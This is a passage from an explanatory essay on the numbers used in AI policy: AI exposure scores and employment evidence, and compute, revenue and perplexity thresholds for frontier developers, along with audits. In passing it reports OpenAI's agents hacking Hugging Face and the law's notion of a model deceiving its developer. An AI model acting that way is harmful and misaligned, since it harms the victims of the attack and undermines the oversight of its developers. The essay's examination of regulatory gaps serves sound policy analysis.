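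They found no widespread job loss. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers (0.89 times its starting level instead of 1.10). Older workers showed no comparable gap.

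Most of the shortfall came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more young workers leaving or losing their jobs. Base pay did not diverge in the same way. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. The 2023 scores do not reflect this distinction.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already followed somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. But it kept growing long after interest rates had peaked, which weakens the popular alternative explanation that higher rates caused it.

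Anthropic tested its own measure on the government's monthly household survey. It compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers and those with no exposure, and found no significant change in the gap since ChatGPT's release. The test could have detected a difference of about one percentage point. Young people started jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, though this was barely statistically significant. These results are compatible with the payroll data, because a graduate who never gets a first job may return to college or stop looking for work, and the survey then doesn't count them as unemployed in any occupation.

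Other tests have had mixed results. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that unemployment had risen less in the more exposed occupations, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*. Researchers at Yale and the Brookings Institution examined 33 months of changes in the mix of occupations and saw no clear relation between exposure and employment, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026) found that rates of finding and switching jobs fell more among workers with high exposure and AI adoption than among others, and that AI's positive link with wage growth had weakened markedly.

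*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a review by the research arm of the AI company Cohere, describes two studies that help explain the mixed results. Frank and colleagues found that individual scores from a decade of research predicted unemployment risk poorly and sometimes contradicted one another. A combination of five scores did better, accounting for 29.8% of the differences between occupations. Klein Teeselink and Carey used job advertisements from 39 countries to distinguish automation of the expert part of a job from automation of the simple part. Only automation of the expert part, which lowers the expertise a job requires, predicted stagnant wages and job losses.

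The choice of rater can also change a test's result. Yin and colleagues estimated AI's effect on employment by county, using the same employment data with exposure scores from different models. One model's scores gave a significant negative effect, and another's gave a positive effect too small to be significant.

### From exposure to 100 million lost jobs

Two estimates made the idea of exposure well known outside economics. In 2023 the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. In January 2024 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that almost 40% of jobs worldwide, and about 60% in rich countries, were exposed to AI. Neither institution predicted that these jobs would disappear. Goldman expected AI to assist most of the affected workers rather than replace them, and the IMF thought that about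 half of the exposed jobs in rich countries might benefit.

Bernie Sanders, the senior minority member of the US Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, asked his staff how AI would affect workers. Their report, *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), concluded that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs in ten years, nearly two-thirds of the total. It estimated losses of 89% among fast-food and counter workers, 64% among accountants and 40% among registered nurses.

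The staff started with 15,638 O\*NET tasks from 774 occupations. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, whether within ten years each task could be automated fully, partially, with a human involved or not at all, and they allowed for robots and other machines as well as language models. Like Eloundou and colleagues, they gave core tasks double weight and averaged the ratings into a score for each occupation. They then converted each score into a percentage of employees displaced, multiplied that by the number of people in the occupation in 2023, and added up the results.

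The estimate becomes a forecast of job loss almost entirely in the conversion from scores to jobs, which the report does not explain. The earlier steps give, at best, an AI model's estimate of what machines will be able to do. Converting that into a number of displaced employees requires assuming that employers will buy the machines and cut staff in proportion, and that demand for the work will not grow. The total also leaves out any jobs that AI creates.

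The report attributes the figure to ChatGPT, although the staff chose the four categories, the ten-year period and the conversion. They were making a case against an industry, which may have found a prediction from its own product harder to dismiss. The staff were closer to Deringer's partisan calculators than to an agency defending itself. They acknowledged some of the weaknesses, writing that no one knows exactly what will happen, that the analysis has all of ChatGPT's limitations, and that it represents one possible future in which companies adopt AI aggressively.

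They took less care with other people's numbers. The report cites Goldman Sachs as predicting the "loss" of 300 million jobs, but the bank wrote that AI could "expose" them. It also cites OpenAI researchers' finding that 46% of jobs could have more than half of their tasks affected. That figure comes from the 2024 version of *GPTs are GPTs*, in *Science*, and includes the effects of likely future software. The article's figure for language models with simple interfaces is 1.8%.

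The press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office opened with a figure of nearly 100 million lost jobs. Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) rounded this up in its headline, though the article said the analysis relied on ChatGPT.

If the losses came at a steady pace, AI and automation would have replaced more than 6 million jobs between the report's publication and June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no sign of economy-wide losses in their payroll data. Employment records therefore don't yet support the 97 million figure, though they give some support to the much narrower claim that young people are struggling to enter exposed occupations. The forecast for 2035 could still be right, because the losses could come late and AI is improving quickly.

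Eloundou and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of reading. They defined exposure as a proxy for economic impact "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects", and they didn't predict when anyone would build or adopt the software. They also warned that if people's work can't be divided into tasks, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". The definition is clear enough that they can fairly disown forecasts of job loss. Still, a statement that 19% of workers may see half of their tasks "impacted" was likely to alarm people who hadn't read the definition.

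According to Cohere's *The future of work debate has an evidence problem* (2026), the IMF and the European Parliament have cited the 2023 paper, and US Senate proposals refer to it. Lund and colleagues complain that policy research keeps using the paper's scores without the limits its authors stated and largely ignores newer measures.

### What the score leaves out

Suppose ten clerks each work 40 hours a week, their tasks take equal time, and 60% of the tasks are directly exposed. If AI exactly halves the time for those tasks, the same work takes 70% of the hours. The exposure score is 60% whether the employer dismisses three clerks, keeps all ten and has them process about 43% more work (if customers want it), or cuts everyone's week to 28 hours for the same weekly pay.

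Which of these happens depends partly on bargaining power. The Senate report cites American dockworkers whose contracts protect them from replacement by machines, and video-game testers at a Microsoft subsidiary whose agreement commits the company to using AI to support workers. Ownership also matters, since shareholders and employees may want different things from the hours saved. To address these questions, the report recommends a 32-hour week without loss of pay, a tax on robots, and laws that would give workers at large companies 20% of the stock and 45% of the seats on the board. A reader could support or oppose all of these proposals without believing that AI will replace 97 million jobs.

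Exposure scores also don't measure the quality of the work. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* compared 754 occupations and found that those with higher exposure tended to score lower for dull, dirty and dangerous conditions. So AI is not mainly reaching the jobs people most need relief from. A score can't show whether AI takes over the part of a job that a worker hates or the part she trained for. In a study described by Lund and colleagues, Shao and colleagues asked 1,500 workers about 844 tasks and found some that AI could do but workers did not want automated.

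Exposure also doesn't measure how badly losing a job would hurt a worker. Sam Manning, who co-wrote *GPTs are GPTs*, later worked on a study that combined exposure with savings, transferable skills, age and the ability to move. It found that highly exposed workers are, on the whole, better placed to adapt than others, although some groups are both exposed and vulnerable. A government that gave retraining money to the most exposed occupations could easily miss the people who need it most.

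Raters can score only the tasks that O\*NET lists. Its compilers add and remove tasks, but work that AI creates has to become established before they can describe it. The database still has no separate category for the data workers, many of them in poorer countries, who help build AI systems.

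## When a number decides what a developer must do

AI developers take on legal duties when certain numbers pass a set value, much as the Army Corps of Engineers could build a dam only if the benefits exceeded the costs. No law requires employers to act when an occupation's exposure score passes 50%.

The officials who apply these laws want to know whether a new model is dangerous. The developer's staff know far more about the model than the officials do, but they have a stake in the answer. Officials may lack the expertise to question them, and taking their word would mean giving up on checking. It is much easier to set a threshold for something that outsiders can count and that tends to go with danger. Officials then have to establish only one quantity, and the company can't escape its duties by insisting that its model is unusually safe.

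### Counting operations

The usual choice is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the scale with Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second. In a week it could perform

312 × 10¹² × 604,800 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations

At that rate, 1,000 chips would need about a year to reach 10²⁵ operations, and 10,000 chips would need about a year to reach 10²⁶. Real training takes longer because chips rarely run at full speed.

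Heim and Koessler give several reasons why compute suits a regulator. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, which can do more harm if they malfunction or people misuse them. A developer can estimate the compute before training begins, so officials hear about a model early enough to act. A company that rents out chips can confirm the figure without revealing how the model works. Small companies mostly stay below the threshold because compute is expensive. The threshold is also difficult to evade, since a developer who uses less compute normally gets a worse model.

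They admit that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They therefore recommend using it only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination, and would base the precautions a developer must take on the results of that examination. Legislators have largely used compute this way.

| Threshold | Where it applies | What it stands in for | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
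| More than 10²⁵ operations | EU AI Act, adopted in 2024 | Capability, and so danger | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| More than 10²⁶ operations | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Capability, and so danger | Publish a report when releasing the model, report critical safety incidents |
| More than $500 million in revenue last year, for a developer that also meets the 10²⁶ test | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Ability to bear the cost | Publish and follow a safety framework, send the state summaries of risks from internal use |

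The European threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk, which leaves some room for argument, whereas California's is a definition. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the count includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Heim and Koessler would have left such stages out, because in 2024 those stages usually added about 1% to the total. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10²⁵ operations on the first stage and 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. The model exceeds the threshold by California's count but not by Heim and Koessler's, so even a count of operations depends on which stages people decide to include.

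### The revenue test

California's legislators arrived at the $500 million revenue threshold by bargaining. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns by raising the threshold from $100 million, dropping a requirement for independent audits and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York defined large developers by their compute before it copied California's revenue test. The state also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The governor signed the amended act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

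The revenue test exempts small companies, but revenue doesn't measure what a company can build. A laboratory with rich investors and no product could train the most capable model in the world without having to publish a safety framework. Because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a company that first passes $500 million in 2027 becomes a large developer only in 2028.

### Capable models below the threshold

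In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer published evidence that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations is now too high. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the count includes reinforcement learning. One reply pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may still be over the threshold.

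If they are, Anthropic remains a frontier developer under California's law and has to publish its safety framework. But the law requires release reports and incident reports only for models above the threshold. A company could therefore release the best model in the world without a report if it trained the model efficiently enough to stay below the threshold.

Heim and Koessler expected better algorithms to weaken the link between compute and capability, though they thought this might happen gradually. If better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would need about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2026, below even the European threshold. The same trend threatens treaties that would monitor only the largest groups of chips. backslashN fears that smaller, unmonitored groups may soon be enough to train a dangerous model.

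Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wants a lower threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the company called 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point when it backed SB 53, and has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. McCandlish thinks the change would affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. Outsiders can't easily check this, since companies usually keep their training compute totals secret.

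McCandlish also blames the compute threshold for the law's failure to cover the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack fell short of the law's reporting threshold. But the law also counts an incident only if it involves death or injury, harm from a risk the law defines as catastrophic, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes such harm more likely. An attack that stole data and hurt nobody could easily fail all these tests, even if the model had used 10²⁷ operations. Lowering the compute threshold alone might therefore leave the next such attack unreported. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen the law after the hack.

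### A limit on the probability of catastrophe

A government worried about catastrophe could instead limit the probability of one directly. Price's comparison with the accident rate of commercial aviation implies such a limit. Heim and Koessler agree that risk estimates would track danger better than compute does, but they think these estimates are much harder to produce, especially early enough to serve as a first filter.

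Suppose a law forbade the release of any model with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. The developer's experts put the chance at 1 in 50,000, and its critics put it at 1 in 100. The official enforcing the law has two estimates that differ by a factor of 500, and no procedure for showing a court which side is mistaken. She has to judge the developer's claims herself, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary. Even nuclear regulators, who had records of pump failures, told their staff in 1979 not to base decisions mainly on the probabilities in the Reactor Safety Study.

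California's law sets numerical thresholds for the harm but not for its likelihood. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An earlier draft before the California State Assembly set the threshold at more than 100 people. The forecasting studies define a catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity, which is more than 16 million times the law's threshold of 50 people, so their forecasts can't serve as estimates of the risk the law covers.

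### The perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Developers would agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor the behaviour of AI to an agreed standard.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Suppose a line of computer code has four tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. Then

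Probability of the whole line = 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.04

Loss = −ln(0.04) / 4 ≈ 0.80

Perplexity = e^0.80 ≈ 2.2

A perplexity of 2.2 means that the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers usually quote the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. OpenAI measures it on its own private code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) puts the loss of GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, at about 0.99. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were solving open mathematical problems by the time the loss had fallen to about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

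Unlike compute, perplexity reflects better algorithms as well as bigger training runs. It also showed a recent, sharp acceleration in progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Suppose developers had agreed on a loss limit of 0.70 when the best model's loss was 0.76. They would have reached the limit in 2.7 years at the old rate and in less than five months at the new one. Negotiators choosing a limit therefore also need a forecast of how fast developers will approach it.

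### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, mainly because loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), oaoage's Japanese summary of his article, gives these figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's own index of general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
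| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. If developers had agreed not to let loss fall below 0.90, they would have had to give up GPT-4.5 but could have kept o3, the more capable model. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would hardly have slowed the company during a period of great progress.

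A limit could also change what companies do. Kaplan expects that developers who can't improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

His remaining objection is that companies can manipulate the figure through how they train a model or set up the test. For instance, a developer decides how its model divides text into tokens, and this changes the loss. If another model gives the line in the four-token example the same overall probability of 0.04 but divides it into five tokens, its loss is 0.64. With three tokens, the loss is 1.07. A limit of 0.70 would forbid the five-token model and allow the three-token one, although they predict the line equally well.

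Writing for the AI Futures Project, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe a cruder trick in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A company could build a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite, which would satisfy any limit. Auditors would notice this, but they might miss a subtler version, and some changes to training would be hard to classify as cheating or honest research. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. Progress could jump if the limit ended or someone stole the discoveries.

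Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They expect people to notice gross cheating and improve the standard, and they argue that a delay can be worthwhile even if some of the lost progress is quickly recovered. But they want a third party to judge compliance, and Pachocki's essay does not name one. Each company now tests its models on its own code, so Kaplan's figures can't be compared with OpenAI's. Larsen and colleagues think an outside group could fairly easily solve this by building a shared test, though the figure would still not reflect reinforcement learning.

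### What developers still judge for themselves

Companies set most of the numbers that aren't written into statute. California requires each large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but lets the developer choose their values. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this arrangement because companies hold much of the expertise and AI changes so fast that detailed rules could lock in bad policy. The state therefore trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims.

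Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which applies if the company either observes or expects a large enough speed-up. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. Acting on an expectation is sensible if the danger could arrive quickly, and a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to volunteer this. But another company with the same evidence could say that it didn't expect such a speed-up, and nobody could show that it had broken the rule.

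Some of Anthropic's risk ratings contain no number. In November it rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as "low". Sherman Kent's colleagues would have disagreed about what "low" meant, and a reader can't tell whether it covers a chance of 1 in 100 or only 1 in a million. Replacing the word with "0.1%" would remove the ambiguity but not show how Anthropic reached its judgement.

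Outside evaluators can reduce the need to take a developer's word. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. A company that only evaluated itself would have been less likely to publish that correction.

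In the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but without the evidence readers can't repeat the estimate and have to trust METR's competence and independence instead. They are still better off than the people who read Evan Hubinger's percentage in September, because someone outside Anthropic has examined the evidence.

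### What an audit adds

Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's legislators considered requiring audits from 2030, a date they chose to give a new auditing industry time to grow, but they dropped the idea.

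All three states let developers black out trade secrets and security details in the documents they publish, but an Illinois developer must give its auditor the unredacted versions, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that auditors must meet criteria for independence, including a financial one. Independent auditors may be hard to find, because few people can do the work and they often change employers. One person who helped write the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic, and one who advised on it has joined OpenAI.

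An audit in Illinois covers compliance with the part of the law on safety frameworks. The auditor's report must describe the developer's compliance or lack of it (DLA Piper, 2026). Suppose a framework promises extra safeguards for any model that completes more than 20% of a set of dangerous tasks, and the company reports a score of 18%. The auditor can check whether staff ran the test properly, left out some attempts or stopped once they had a convenient result. That check makes the 18% much more believable. But the company chose the 20% threshold, and if it had chosen 60%, it could pass the audit with a far more dangerous model.

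Financial auditors work within similar limits, but they use accounting standards that the company did not write. AI auditors will have few such standards until governments or professional bodies agree on which tests count and what scores are acceptable. Until then, an audit mainly shows whether a developer has kept its own promises.

### Rules against discretion

The best argument for thresholds is that they constrain both officials and developers. An official can't spare a friend's company or pursue one that has criticised her, and a developer can't exempt itself by declaring its own model safe. If officials could instead examine any model that worried them, they might catch the efficient Claude models that California's threshold misses, but they could also favour some companies over others. The EU's act combines the two approaches by letting the Commission designate a model as posing systemic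 risk even if it falls below the compute threshold.

Companies can exploit a rule that leaves no such discretion. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines loopholes in compute thresholds and suggests how lawmakers could close them. Anthropic's experience suggests a harder problem, which is that a developer trying to train its models cheaply can end up below the threshold without intending to evade it.

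A crude measure can be good enough for deciding which developers to question but a poor basis for deciding which must stop, because such errors matter more in the second case. If a compute threshold catches a harmless model, the developer has to write some reports. If a perplexity limit is set in the wrong place, it could stop useful research or make a dangerous model appear to have passed a safety test.

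The numbers also need updating. California's Attorney General lost the power to change them, and the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The law directs the department to favour definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets all three criteria well, but capability tests meet them poorly because nobody can test a model before it exists and the results depend on the testers' skill. The easiest recommendation would be to keep counting operations but lower the threshold to 10²⁵. That would cover more of today's models, until developers learned to build equally capable ones with fewer operations.
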